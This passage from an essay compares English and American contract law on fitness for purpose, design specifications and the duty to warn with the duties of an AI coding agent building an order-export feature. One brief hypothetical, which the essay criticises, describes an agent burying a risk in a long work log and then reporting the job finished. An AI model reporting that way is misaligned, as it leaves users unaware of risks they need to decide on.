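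Lord Denning also thought the outcome fair because Duckhams could recover from Greaves, which had left the whole design to the engineers. A software firm that uses an AI agent could end up in the position Greaves would have been in if the engineers had not been liable. It may have promised its client a working shop while its own supplier has promised only care or, under many AI providers' terms, less than that.

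### Digital content

The British rules for goods were written for physical objects and fit software badly. The law firm Ignition Law advises that downloads and software licences typically fall outside the Sale of Goods Act. For consumers, Parliament filled the gap with the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under sections 34 to 36, digital content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for any particular purpose the consumer made known, and as described. The Act defines digital content as data produced and supplied in digital form, which includes software and apps. These requirements generally apply only if the consumer has paid for the content. If it falls short, the consumer can require the trader to repair or replace it.

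These are duties of result, as for goods. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the similarity is deliberate and follows the recommendations of an earlier study, the Bradgate Report. But the reasonable person's expectations vary with the product. Someone who buys a song expects it to play to the end, but few people expect a large new program to have no bugs.

The European Union's Digital Content Directive of 2019 divides similar duties into subjective and objective requirements. Subjective requirements come from the particular contract, and include the agreed description and features and fitness for any purpose that the consumer made known and the trader accepted. Objective requirements apply even if the contract doesn't mention them. The content must be fit for the normal uses of its type, taking into account any technical standards, and must have the qualities that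 consumers can reasonably expect, including security. A trader can depart from an objective requirement only if it specifically tells the consumer about the departure and the consumer expressly accepts it, separately from the general terms of service.

Neither law protects the shop owner, because she is buying for her business. The laws are still a useful comparison, because legislators who had software in mind chose duties of result for finished products. The directive's objective requirements also expressly cover what the owner left unsaid about strangers and the download link.

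### "For our accountant's year-end return"

Suppose the owner had written, "Add a button that exports customer orders as a CSV file for our accountant's year-end return." The mention of the accountant's return doesn't change the quality duty. The file must still open, have columns that line up, and contain all the orders it should. But it matters a great deal for fitness, because she has made a particular purpose known.

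An ordinary export can give one total for each order, but an accountant needs the tax and any refund shown separately, the date of each sale, and amounts stored as numbers so the spreadsheet can add them. The file has to cover the shop's financial year, which may not start in January. Whether to include cancelled orders was open before, but now leaving out an order that the shop later refunded may hide a payment from the accountant, and including it without the refund overstates the income. Listing it with its status and the sum refunded avoids both errors. Small faults also matter more, because someone checking what sold well may never notice that three orders in 4,000 are missing, but the figures in the tax return will be wrong.

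The new purpose also makes some information unnecessary. The accountant may need each customer's country, because tax can depend on it, but is unlikely to need most of their phone numbers.

Much as with the boilers, the owner relies on the agent for only part of the job. She relies on it to find the right records and add them up correctly, but not to decide how the law taxes a gift voucher, which is the accountant's field, or to supply the date of her year end, which she knows better than the agent does. If the accountant's software accepts only an unusual column layout that nobody mentioned, the agent isn't at fault, for the reason Lord Steyn gave about the camshafts.

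Six words probably would not turn a duty of care into a promise of the result. *Greaves* depended on a whole course of dealing, and the order lacks the clear words that CMS has in mind. But because of those six words, a careful programmer would run the export for one complete year and compare its total with the shop's own sales report, which takes a few minutes. An agent that skipped this check and delivered a file with missing orders would fall short under either duty.

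The two duties lead to different results when the check succeeds but the file is still wrong. Suppose staff had issued some refunds directly through the payment company's website, so the shop's database had no record of them. The export and the sales report would agree, but both would overstate the year's income. An agent that had promised fitness for purpose would have broken that promise, however thorough it had been. Under a duty of care, the owner would bear the loss unless a competent programmer would have known that shops often make refunds this way and looked for them.

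## Is following the specification enough if the result fails?

In the propeller case, the maker followed every measurement in the order and still lost, because the fault was in something the order had left to the maker's skill. The dispute is harder when the worker does exactly what the order requires and the result fails because the customer's own instructions were faulty. For example, the shop owner might list the columns she wants in the export but forget refunds, so the file overstates the year's income. Either she is responsible for choosing the wrong columns, or the agent is for failing to deliver a usable file. Courts have settled many disputes of this kind, and the answer depends first on what sort of instruction the customer gave.

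### Method and result

A design specification tells the worker how to do the work, while a performance specification sets the result and leaves the worker to decide how to reach it. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for disputes over US government contracts, relies on a definition from 1987. In *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025), it wrote that design specifications "explicitly state how the contract is to be performed and permit no deviations". To tell the two types apart, the court looks mainly at how much discretion the contractor had.

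"Build the wall nine inches thick and leave it unrendered" is a design specification, and "build a wall that keeps the rain out" is a performance specification. Many contracts contain both kinds. In 2016 the General Services Administration, which manages the US government's buildings, sought bids for part of a utilities plant serving the Department of Homeland Security. It supplied a design about 30 per cent complete, and the winning contractor, Balfour Beatty, had to finish the design and build the plant. One drawing included the instruction to "match existing building foundations", which were 18 inches thick. The agency's consultants calculated a thickness of 24 inches. Balfour Beatty ended up building a slab 43 to 53 inches thick to carry the equipment and columns.

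A contract appeals board refused to compensate Balfour Beatty for the thicker slab because it thought the company should have raised the mismatch between the drawing and the calculations before winning the contract. The Federal Circuit disagreed in *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025). Although the agency had described its documents as conceptual, the instruction to match an 18-inch slab was definite enough to be a design specification. The calculations would not have warned anyone, since the final slab was almost twice as thick as they indicated. The ventilation requirements in the same project were a performance specification, so Balfour Beatty had to bear the extra cost when generators that met them turned out to be too large for the building.

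### The wind farm at Robin Rigg

In the leading English case, *MT Højgaard v E.ON*, the contract set both a method and a result, and the method contained a mistake. In May 2006 two companies in the E.ON energy group invited bids to design and install foundations for 60 wind turbines at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland. MT Højgaard won the contract.

The Court of Appeal's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate and Renewables* (2015) explains how the foundations worked. The builder drives a steel pile, here just over four metres across, into the seabed. A steel cylinder called the transition piece, here weighing about 120 tonnes, fits over the pile and supports the turbine tower. Grout fills the gap between them, and friction between the grout and the steel stops the transition piece from sliding down. Builders can strengthen the joint with shear keys, small ridges of weld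 that project into the grout, but these can also concentrate stress and damage the grout. Of the eight existing offshore wind farms with such joints, two had shear keys.

E.ON's technical requirements told the contractor to follow J101, a design standard that the Norwegian certification agency DNV had published in 2004. J101 gave this formula for the strength that friction provides over each unit of surface:

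τ = (μE / K) × (δ / R)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction, E is the stiffness of steel, K is a stiffness factor for the joint, R is the radius of the pile, and δ is the height of the irregularities on the steel surface. J101 set δ at 0.00037 times R, or about 0.8 millimetres on these piles. That made δ/R the same for every pile, so wide piles seemed to grip as well as narrow ones, although the roughness of rolled steel doesn't grow with the size of the pile. DNV later found that its value for δ was wrong by a factor of about ten, so designers who had used it had greatly overestimated how much weight the joints could hold.

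MT Højgaard's designers, the engineering firm Rambøll, applied the formula, found more than enough strength and left out the shear keys. DNV evaluated and approved the design. The contractor finished the foundations in February 2009. That year the transition pieces at Egmond aan Zee, another wind farm without shear keys, began to slip, and DNV discovered its error. In April 2010 the transition pieces at Robin Rigg began to slip too. The two sides agreed on a repair cost of €26.25 million and left the courts to decide who should pay it.

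Much of the contract required only that the contractor take care, by working with due diligence and following recognised standards and good industry practice. But the works also had to be fit for their purpose as determined by the specification. The decisive sentence was in the technical requirements, just after the instruction to use J101: "The design of the foundations shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years".

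In 2014 the High Court held MT Højgaard liable. Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart found that the company had not been negligent, because it had reasonably relied on the J101 standard, but he held that the contract required the foundations to last 20 years as well as comply with J101.

The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2015. Lord Justice Jackson accepted that a contract can impose a "double obligation", under which the contractor must meet the specified standards and also do whatever else the promised result requires. He did not think this contract did. Most of it referred to a "design life" of 20 years, which is a weaker promise. J101 aims for an annual chance of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so even a sound design has a chance of up to about 1 in 500 of failing within 20 years. Jackson also expected a guarantee to appear in the main conditions, where a bidder would notice it and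 allow for it in the price, rather than in the technical requirements, which ranked only fourth among the contract documents. When he asked what the contractor should have done beyond following J101, E.ON's barrister said it had to "go the extra mile", which did not clarify the matter for him. He called the provisions about a 20-year lifetime "too slender a thread" to support a warranty.

In August 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the first result. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the sentence could mean that the foundations would actually last 20 years, or that their design could be expected to make them last that long. The court did not need to choose, because the foundations met neither requirement. HSF Kramer's *Contractors liability for design interpreting potentially conflicting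 standards* (2017) reports that Lord Neuberger saw a strong argument for the second meaning. The contract normally barred claims about faults that appeared more than two years after handover, which would make a 20-year guarantee rather odd.

Following J101 did not excuse the contractor. E.ON had described its requirements as a minimum and had made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design needed to be more rigorous. Neuberger held that when a contract sets two different standards, the contractor must meet the more demanding one. He would have reached the same result without the word "minimum". If a contractor agrees both to a design and to a result that the design can't achieve, the courts generally expect the contractor to bear the risk, even if the customer specified or approved the design.

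In an article for Keating Chambers, Paul Buckingham, one of E.ON's barristers, answers Jackson's point about the hidden guarantee. He notes that construction contracts typically define a project's purpose in their technical requirements, so a contractor should expect to find it there.

One answer to Jackson's question about the extra mile is that the contract left the decision about shear keys to MT Højgaard, and the experts on both sides agreed that shear keys would have prevented the slipping. The case digest *MT Hojgaard As v EON Climate and Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* lists this freedom to decide among the Supreme Court's reasons. But a careful contractor had no particular reason to add shear keys. The contract did require test data from a contractor that left them out, and MT Højgaard supplied none. The Court of Appeal held that this was a breach but awarded only £10, because the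 trial judge had found that tests probably would not have revealed the weakness.

MT Højgaard therefore paid €26.25 million for somebody else's mistake, which it could not reasonably have been expected to catch. The better defence of this kind of outcome is that the contractor had agreed to a result, so its care did not affect its liability. HSF Kramer instead argues that expert contractors should verify their designs "rather than blindly following standards", which is a weak argument here, given the finding about the tests.

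### Nine inches of wall

A worker who follows the customer's design usually isn't liable when it fails, unless the worker promised a particular result. In *Lynch v Thorne* (1956), a buyer agreed to buy a plot with a partly built house, which the builder would finish to a detailed specification attached to the agreement. The specification called for nine-inch walls without rendering (a protective outer coat). Within days of the buyer moving in, rain came through a wall and made a room uninhabitable.

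The buyer argued that the builder had impliedly promised a house fit to live in. The court held that no such term applied to the wall. The textbook chapter *Chapter 24 Fitness for purpose terms implied by common law* explains that the builder could not have made the wall waterproof without departing from the specification. The parties had agreed exactly what the wall would be, and an implied term may not contradict an express one. The chapter contrasts this with the propeller case, where the maker had to decide the thickness of the blades, while the builder had nothing comparable to decide.

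The result is hard on a buyer who doesn't know what driving rain does to an unrendered wall. The court treated his agreement to the specification as enough, though he couldn't properly weigh the alternatives. The same problem arises when any customer approves a technical plan without understanding it, and it matters more for a shop owner than for an energy company.

The cases also differ because MT Højgaard, in Robin Rigg, could have satisfied both parts of its contract by using J101 and adding shear keys, whereas the builder in *Lynch v Thorne* could not have rendered the wall without departing from the agreed design.

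### The sewer in Brooklyn

The American rule is more generous to workers who follow the customer's plans. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard using the government's plans. A brick sewer crossed the site, and he had to move a section of it first. The plans specified the size, material and position of the new section. Spearin followed them fully, and the government accepted the work.

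About a year later, a sudden downpour coincided with a high tide. Water backed up, burst the relocated sewer in several places and flooded the excavation for the dock. Investigators found a dam about five feet high inside a connecting seven-foot sewer, elsewhere in the Navy Yard, that had been diverting most of the water into the smaller sewer. The dam was not on the city's plan or the drawings the government had given Spearin, and the project's officials didn't know about it. They did know that the sewers in this low-lying area had sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin. He had briefly looked over the site and asked the yard's engineers about conditions, but had not investigated the sewers.

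The repair would have cost about $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government paid for the damage and either made the sewers safe or took responsibility for future flooding. The government insisted that the problem was his. After 15 months of correspondence, the Secretary of the Navy cancelled the contract and took over the site.

Justice Brandeis began with the rule that someone who agrees to do a possible thing for a fixed price gets no extra money when the job turns out to be harder than expected. A builder therefore ordinarily bears the risk that the ground will sink. But if the builder has to follow the owner's plans, the owner is responsible for defects in them. The government had prescribed the sewer's dimensions and position, so it had impliedly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate.

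The government relied on clauses that required the contractor to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until completion. Brandeis held that these general duties did not override the warranty. Spearin had to compare the drawings and report discrepancies, but did not have to research the history of the local drains or judge whether the government's sewer would be adequate. He might have borne the risk of an inadequate sewer if the contract had said nothing about how to relocate it.

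Spearin had spent $210,939.18 and received $129,758.32. The court upheld an award of $141,180.86, which covered the difference plus the $60,000 profit he would have made. The government had argued for $7,907.98, and Spearin had asked for $63,658.70 more than he got.

### How far Spearin goes

American lawyers call this owner's warranty the Spearin doctrine. It doesn't apply to performance specifications, since a contractor who chooses the method can't blame the owner for it. The dispute in *Sheffield Korte* was about whether a drawing was a performance specification. The US Army Corps of Engineers hired Sheffield Korte to design and build an Army Reserve centre in Maryland for about $21.4 million. Its concept drawings showed a stormwater facility, which the company took to mean a single central system such as a pond. After winning the contract, the company told the Corps that local rules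 required many small features spread across the site, and asked for $1.8 million more. The Corps refused but paid $418,406 towards the cost of meeting the local rules, and later asked for that money back.

The Federal Circuit decided for the Corps in May 2025. The drawings described the facility as approximate and left its actual size and location to the contractor, and the specification required a design that complied with local rules. Because the company had considerable discretion, this was a performance specification, so the Corps had warranted nothing about the drawing. The company had to repay the money.

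Sheffield Korte Joint Venture (2025) asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the Spearin warranty covers a concept design that the government supplies, but in January 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, leaving the appeals court's decision in place. Goo (2026), a construction lawyer, thinks that decision weakens the doctrine and expects bidders to ask more questions and set higher prices. That may overstate the change. The distinction between design and performance specifications is decades old, the decision is nonprecedential and so doesn't bind later panels of judges, and two months earlier the same appeals court had applied the warranty to Balfour Beatty's foundation slab.

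The contractor's knowledge also matters. Brandeis relied on earlier cases that gave relief to contractors misled by statements in the specifications. If Spearin had known about the dam before he bid, he could hardly have claimed that the plans misled him. Whether a contractor who notices a defect must report it is a separate question.

Finally, the owner pays only for costs the defect caused. The Federal Circuit requires that they flow "proximately" from the defective specification, meaning directly enough for the law to count them. If the Brooklyn excavation had flooded because Spearin's workers left a pipe open, he could not have recovered his costs by pointing to the dam. The £10 award at Robin Rigg reflects the same kind of limit on damages for the contractor's breach.

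### Blackfriars Bridge

English law has no general equivalent of the Spearin warranty. In *Thorn v Mayor and Commonality of London* (House of Lords, 1876), a contractor had agreed to replace the old Blackfriars Bridge. The specification required wrought-iron caissons, large watertight chambers for building the piers, as shown on the drawings. The caissons proved unsuitable, and the change of plan caused delay and expense. The contractor claimed that the City had impliedly warranted that the bridge could be built according to its specification. According to *Thorn v London Corp* on isurv, a reference service for surveyors, the City had described the plans as "believed to be correct" but had not guaranteed them.

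The House of Lords refused to imply the warranty. It expected a bidder to check that the work was practicable before naming a price. isurv's *Tharsis Sulphur & Copper Company v McElroy & Sons* describes a similar decision about iron girders. The contractor couldn't make them as thin as the customer had specified, and the engineers had not expressly told it to use thicker metal. The House of Lords held that the contractor had taken the risk that it could not make the girders as specified, so it could not recover the extra cost.

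These decisions are consistent with *Lynch v Thorne*, where the builder was not liable because he had followed the plan. The buyer there wanted compensation from the builder for a bad wall, while Thorn wanted the customer to pay for the trouble that the customer's design had caused him. An English worker who follows a bad plan may therefore have a defence when the customer complains about the result, but no right to more money when the plan makes the job harder. In *Spearin* the American court applied one rule to both questions, and held that the contractor was not responsible for the sewer and could recover his losses.

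### Who chose, and who promised

In most of these cases, the risk of a bad choice falls on the person who made it, unless the other side promised the result. The government chose the sewer, so it bore the loss. The specification in *Lynch v Thorne* set out how to build the wall, so the buyer bore the loss from the damp. Sheffield Korte was free to choose a stormwater system, so it had to pay for the one that the law required. MT Højgaard had to use J101, but it was liable because it had promised foundations designed to last. Blackfriars fits this principle less well, because the City chose the caissons but Thorn bore the loss. The best explanation is that Thorn had promised a finished bridge for his price and the City had promised nothing about how easy it would be to build.

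The first half of the principle makes sense because the person who makes a choice is usually in the best position to consider the alternatives, and will take more care if they bear the loss from a mistake. The second half lets the parties move the risk when one of them is willing to take it on for a price. Courts disagree most about this half, because a customer may dictate the method so tightly that the promised result becomes impossible.

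A 2021 column in a magazine published by the American Society of Civil Engineers describes an Illinois dispute over a specification that could not produce the required result. Tishman, the main contractor for a 21-storey glass building, hired Christopher Glass & Aluminum to supply the outer walls. The contract named one manufacturer's window system, to be used "exclusively", and also set a maximum rate of heat loss, which that system couldn't meet. The parties found another supplier, the job ran late, and Tishman dismissed Christopher Glass and sued it for more than $16 million. Tishman lost and had to pay Christopher Glass $1.6 million.

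The Illinois appeal court held that Tishman, by insisting on the system, had taken the risk that it would fail. It made no difference that the manufacturer, Christopher Glass's own supplier, had proposed the system at a meeting before the contract, or that Christopher Glass may have vouched for it. Tishman was an experienced company with several systems to choose from, and it had written its choice into the contract in terms that did not allow an equivalent product.

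English judges might well have decided the Illinois case differently. On Neuberger's approach, a supplier that agrees to a heat-loss figure usually bears the risk that the specified design can't reach it. In 1966 the Supreme Court of Canada similarly held a contractor to a five-year guarantee that a roof would be weathertight, although the owner had specified an unsuitable material. The English and Canadian approach gives effect to an explicit promise, but Christopher Glass could have kept its promise only by breaking another part of the contract. MT Højgaard was not in that position, so the Illinois decision makes more sense as a rule for cases where the customer forbids every alternative than as a general objection to the Robin Rigg result.

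### The columns that left out refunds

Suppose the shop owner writes, "Export customer orders as a CSV file with these columns and no others: order number, date, customer name, total." Later she finds that the file doesn't show refunds. Her list is a design specification, and an agent that followed it is in much the same position as the builder in *Lynch v Thorne*. She chose the columns, even if she didn't think about refunds. If she wants refunds included, she is asking for a change, and the agent has made no mistake that it should fix for free.

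The agent is still responsible for everything she left to it, including choices that are easy to miss. If the shop's database stores both the amount charged and the amount left after refunds, "total" could mean either. An agent that picks one is making its own choice and can't defend a bad choice by pointing to the list of columns.

Looser wording leaves more to the agent's judgment. If the owner writes "something like order number, date, name and total", she has given a sketch, much like the Corps' drawing of the stormwater facility. An agent that copies the sketch when the shop's records show it won't work makes the same mistake as Sheffield Korte.

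She might instead list the four columns and add that the file is for the accountant's year-end return, which specifies both a method and a purpose. If nothing in her message rules out other columns, the agent can satisfy both by treating the four as a minimum and adding one for refunds, as MT Højgaard could have added shear keys. If she wrote "and no others", the agent can't satisfy both, and the cases differ on what follows. Under the Illinois approach, the restriction is her responsibility. An English court would look for a promise that the accountant could use the file, and a few words about its purpose probably don't amount to one. Under either approach, the agent should tell her about the conflict, for the reasons behind the duty to warn.

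The refunds that never reach the shop's database are more like the dam in the sewer. Suppose the owner tells the agent to take all refunds from a particular table, and neither of them knows the table is incomplete. She chose the source, so on the reasoning in *Spearin* the gap is her risk. A general line in the repository instruction file telling agents to check their work wouldn't shift that risk to the agent, just as the clauses about examining the site didn't shift it to the contractor. But if the agent had seen a note in the code saying that the table omits some refunds, it couldn't claim that her instruction had misled it.

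Now suppose she states only the goal: "Our accountant needs a file of last year's orders for the tax return." This is a performance specification. The agent has to work out which columns an accountant needs, and it can't excuse a missing refund column by saying she never mentioned refunds, because she left that decision to it. It also has more freedom, so it could put refunds in the same file or a second one if the accountant could use either.

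Many coding agents complicate this by proposing a plan and asking the user to approve it. If the agent suggests the four columns and the owner clicks "approve", it isn't obvious who chose them. In the Illinois case, Tishman had to accept a system that its subcontractor's supplier had recommended, but Tishman was a large builder with its own architect to consult. A shop owner who glances at four column names and sees nothing wrong has relied on the agent to know what an accountant needs. It would be fairer to treat the columns as the agent's choice, unless it had told her that the file would leave out refunds.

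## When must the worker warn the customer or ask a question?

The builder in *Lynch v Thorne* wasn't liable for the damp room because he had built the wall that the buyer ordered. But *Is There a Duty to Warn?* (Society for Computers and Law, 2003) points out that anyone in the building trade would have known that nine inches of plain brick was the wrong way to make an outside wall. The builder could have told the buyer so in a minute. English judges have disagreed about when a worker has to warn the customer, and American courts have their own rule for contractors who see a contradiction in the customer's documents.

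### The roof at Ford

The leading English case is *Plant Construction v Clive Adams Associates*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 1999. Ford hired Plant Construction to install two engine mounts in pits at a research centre in Essex, and Plant subcontracted the work below ground to JMH Construction. JMH had to remove the concrete base of a steel column that supported the roof, so the roof needed temporary support. Ford's representative on site ordered JMH to use four vertical props between the underside of the floor and the roof trusses, according to Building's *Contractors have a duty to point out any unsafe design flaws*. JMH told Plant several times that it doubted the props were adequate, but installed them anyway. The roof collapsed one night in heavy rain, when nobody was there. Plant paid damages to Ford and sued JMH and the consulting engineers, Clive Adams Associates.

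Judge Hicks, who tried the case, found that JMH's contract obliged it to obey Ford's representative, so JMH was not responsible for the design of the props. He still held it liable for 20 per cent of the damages. According to CMS's *Contractor's duty to warn restated*, he reasoned that JMH's duty of care included advising Plant that the design was inadequate, and that JMH had not gone far enough in expressing its doubts.

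The Court of Appeal agreed that JMH had a duty to warn. Lord Justice May said that the extent of the ordinary duty of reasonable care and skill depends on the circumstances of each contract. Here an experienced contractor knew that the design was obviously dangerous, not just defective, which made an "overwhelming case" for a duty to warn. JMH "could have protested more vigorously". The court then asked Judge Hicks to decide what a stronger protest would have achieved. He found that either someone would have produced a safe design or JMH would have refused to go on. Building Law Monthly's *Causation and Concurrent Cause* reports that he treated JMH's failure as one of two causes that together brought down the roof, which was enough to make it liable.

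This is hard on JMH, which had mentioned the danger and then done what its contract required. But Plant, which could have raised the matter with Ford, evidently didn't grasp how serious it was, and a warning is only useful if the recipient understands that they have a decision to make. CMS advises contractors to give warnings clearly and in writing. A coding agent that notes a risk in the middle of a long work log and then reports that the job is finished has done roughly what JMH did.

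### Defects the worker should have noticed

The Court of Appeal expressly left open whether a contractor must warn about a defect it should have known about but didn't, or about one that isn't dangerous.

An earlier decision, *Lindenberg v Canning* (1992), went against a contractor who should have known the plans were wrong. A developer making two basement flats in a Kensington house gave the builder plans that marked some walls around the chimney-breasts as not load-bearing. The builder took them out without propping anything, and the floors above sagged. Judge Newey held that the error was so plain that a competent builder would have had "grave doubts" about the plans. At the very least, the builder should have raised the point with the surveyor, and he should have used props even if the surveyor had reassured him.

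Later judges have also accepted that a worker can be liable for a danger it missed. In *J Murphy v Johnston Precast* (2008), Johnston supplied Murphy with a plastic water pipe for a tunnel in London, and the pipe later burst. Johnston had not promised that the pipe would be suitable for a tunnel full of foam concrete, because nobody mentioned foam concrete before the contract. But Johnston learned about the foam concrete before the pipe was installed, and the judge thought it would be absurd if a specialist supplier could then keep quiet about a problem just because the contract was already made. He held that Johnston had to warn Murphy of any problem it knew about or reasonably ought to have known about. Johnston had not breached this duty, because nothing it knew or should have known about foam concrete would have alarmed it.

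The duty to warn has limits. In *Aurum v Avonforce* (2000), a specialist subcontractor strengthened the foundations of a London house. According to isurv's *Aurum Investments Ltd v Avonforce Ltd*, the main contractor dug out the basement two months later without any sideways support for the new foundations, and they collapsed. The subcontractor had no duty to warn about this because it had no reason to suspect that the main contractor would work unsafely. *Building* magazine took the case to mean that a contractor has a duty to warn only if it at least knows the circumstances that point to the danger, and concluded that contractors don't have to search a design for hidden errors.

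The judge in *Goldswain v Beltec* (2015) applied the same limit to a professional. The owners of another London flat hired the engineers Beltec to design a cellar conversion and a separate firm to build it. A Beltec engineer inspected the first section of the new foundations, told the builder to replace it, and went through the drawings with him. The builder never put in the concrete slab that the drawings required, and the house collapsed. PNBA's *Goldswain (and Anor) v Beltec Limited (t/a BCS Consulting) (and Anor)* (2015), a case note from an association of barristers, sets out the principles that Mr Justice Akenhead drew from earlier decisions. The duty to warn is part of the duty of care, so its extent depends on what the customer hired the professional to do. It can cover a danger that a careful professional ought to have recognised, but a mere possibility that someone else will do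 bad work later is unlikely to be enough. Beltec was not liable because, when its engineer visited, the builder had dug only one small hole and the house was in no danger.

Under these decisions, what a worker ought to know depends heavily on what the job requires the worker to examine. An agent that adds the export button has to read the code that handles downloads. If that code lets anyone fetch a file without signing in, the agent ought to notice and tell the owner, even if the fault was there before the agent started work. It has no similar reason to inspect the payroll code.

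### When only money is at stake

Judge Newey had required contractors to warn about defects that threatened nobody's safety. In *Equitable Debenture Assets Corporation v Moss* (1984), a case about the outer walls of an office block, he considered what the directors of the two companies would have said if someone had asked them, when they made the contract, whether a contractor who came to believe the design wouldn't work should say so. He thought they would have agreed at once that it should. This is the reasoning behind terms implied in fact.

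Two other judges rejected such a duty. One of them, Judge Lewis, heard a case about faulty floors in an Oxford University Press book warehouse. The publisher had hired expert architects, so it wasn't relying on its builders for design advice. He also foresaw practical difficulties if builders had to raise design questions with a customer who had paid an expert to answer them. The Court of Appeal in *Plant* noted that the cases recognising a duty tended to involve physical danger and the others did not, but it did not say that either group was wrong.

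Danger is not a very satisfactory test for when a duty to warn arises. May himself said that the problem of purely financial loss arises when there is no contract and a claimant must rely on the general law of negligence. Under a contract, customers regularly recover money they have lost through careless work. SCL sees no reason in principle why a duty of care shouldn't include a duty to warn about financial loss, although it expects courts to be reluctant if the contract sets out each side's obligations in detail. May explained *Lynch v Thorne* by pointing to the detailed contract, but a duty to warn would not have contradicted the specification there, because the builder could have warned the buyer about the rain and still built exactly what the contract described.

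The decisions fit better with a test of whether the customer relies on the worker's knowledge. *Stephenson Blake v Streets Heaver*, a software case, supports this. A manufacturer hired a consultant to help it choose and install a computer system, asking for a proven package that needed little alteration. The consultant largely accepted one supplier's claims about its software and recommended that supplier, but the software was full of errors and parts of it did not yet exist. Judge Hicks held that a consultant with a duty of reasonable care had to check such claims and tell the client "in plain terms" if no suitable system was available. The client stood to lose only money, but it had no other expert to ask.

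The shop owner who listed four columns and forgot about refunds is more like the manufacturer than the publisher, because she has no expert, such as an architect, advising her. If the agent can see refunds in the database and knows that the file is for a tax return, the duty to warn requires it to tell her that the four columns leave them out.

### A gap under the basin

The problem arises earlier in American government contracts, when contractors are still working out a price from the government's documents. The classic decision is the United States Court of Claims' *Blount Brothers Construction Company v. United States* (1965). In 1956 the Navy ordered a test basin in Maryland with a concrete slab floor. Under part of the slab, the rock lay too deep to support it, which left a gap. Blount thought it could leave the existing soil there. The Navy made it dig out 3,146 cubic yards of muck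 and sand and pour concrete instead, and refused to pay the extra $99,099.

The written specifications did not settle the point, and the drawings conflicted. One showed the rock sloping away beneath the slab, with the space between them left blank. The government's main witness conceded that a reasonable reader would take the blank space for earth. A cross-section of the middle of the basin marked a gap of about three feet as concrete. A third drawing filled the gap with dots, which the government said meant concrete, although the key to the drawings showed concrete as dots mixed with small triangles.

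The court decided for Blount because both readings were reasonable. When the government writes documents that can reasonably be read in two ways, the courts adopt the reading less favourable to the government, because it could have written them more clearly. The Navy's designers believed that the slab needed a firm base to withstand violently churning water, but this didn't help the government because nobody had told the bidders.

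The court said a bidder can't rely on that rule if the ambiguity is patent, meaning that a reasonable reader would notice the contradiction or gap before starting. The bidder has to ask about a patent ambiguity even if the invitation to bid doesn't mention questions. A bidder who has actually noticed a major discrepancy must report it too. But bidders don't have to "exercise clairvoyance in spotting hidden ambiguities". Blount was pricing a contract of almost $10 million under time pressure, from 264 drawings and some ten pounds of specifications, and could understandably miss a doubtful point worth about $100,000. The court accepted that an alert bidder with enough time might have asked about the dots, but it did not require that much of Blount.

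According to the Department of Justice's *Ambiguities*, a bidder who stays silent about a patent, or "glaring", ambiguity loses the benefit of the rule that ambiguities are read against the drafter. Without this exception, a bidder could spot a contradiction, price the job on the cheaper reading, win the contract and then demand more money for the other. The exception works like one of Ayres and Gertner's penalty defaults. *Appeal of Cherry Hill Construction, Inc* (Harrison 1988), a Maryland dispute over the gravel base for a wall, held that a bidder must at least try to ask, even if it expects no useful answer, and must file a protest if nobody listens.

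JMH had to pay for part of the damage in *Plant*, but an American bidder that stays silent only loses its claim for extra payment, as does a contractor who knew of the defect in a *Spearin* case.

Blount's excuse, the volume of paper, would be weaker for an AI agent, which can compare 264 files in minutes and so has less reason to miss a contradiction between two of them. However, a standard based on what a human programmer could notice in an afternoon is easier for users to understand and for courts to apply. If agents become better readers than programmers, the standard of the reasonable reader will probably have to rise.

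### What federal contracts tell the builder to do

*Specifications and Drawings for Construction* (1997) is a standard clause on contradictory documents in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's main set of purchasing rules. If the drawings differ from the specifications, the specifications prevail. The contractor must promptly submit any discrepancy in the figures, drawings or specifications to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. The officer must promptly decide in writing, and a contractor who makes an adjustment without that decision does so "at its own risk and expense".

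The Defense Department's supplement to the regulation, DFARS, goes further. Under *Contract Drawings and Specifications* (2000), the contractor must check the drawings as soon as they arrive, compare them all before laying out the work, and report discrepancies. It is responsible for errors that these checks would have prevented, a heavier burden than Blount had. The clause also settles some conflicts in advance, with large-scale drawings prevailing over small-scale ones and written figures over measurements taken from the drawing.

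The DFARS clause treats omissions differently. If the documents leave out a detail that is "manifestly necessary" to carry out their intent, or that contractors customarily provide, the contractor must still provide it. The contractor can't stop work to ask whether the government wants it, or charge extra because the documents left it out.

An agent can use the two clauses together to decide which gaps to fill and which to ask about. It doesn't have to ask the shop owner whether an address that contains a comma should stay in one column, because any competent programmer would keep it there. But if she asks for dates in the form 31/12/2025 and the repository instruction file requires 2025-12-31 in every export, that is a discrepancy. The agent should ask her about it unless the project has stated which instruction prevails, as the federal clauses do. The phrase "at its own risk and expense"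 is harder to apply to agents, because the owner is the one who loses time when the agent guesses wrong.

### When is a question worth asking?

Many gaps are neither obvious contradictions nor customary details. For these, the agent can compare the likely cost of a mistake with the cost of a question. Let p be the chance that its best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c what it costs the user to answer. The agent should ask when

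p × L > c

This is the same calculation that decided between the two kinds of default rule, but for one user instead of a hundred.

Suppose the owner asks for a button that exports "orders for 2025". A customer ordered on 30 December 2025 and paid by bank transfer on 2 January 2026. The order belongs in the file only if "for 2025" refers to the order date rather than the payment date. The shop's other reports go by order date, so the agent estimates a 20 per cent chance that she means payment date. Reading and answering a question would take £2 worth of her time.

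If she only wants to look through the year's orders, she will notice a wrong guess and the agent can change it, at a loss of perhaps £6. The expected loss is 0.2 × £6 = £1.20, which is less than the £2 cost of asking, so the agent should go ahead. If the file is for the tax return and a mistake would cost £300 to correct later, the expected loss is £60 and the agent should ask. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above one in three for the £6 mistake and above one in 150 for the £300 mistake.

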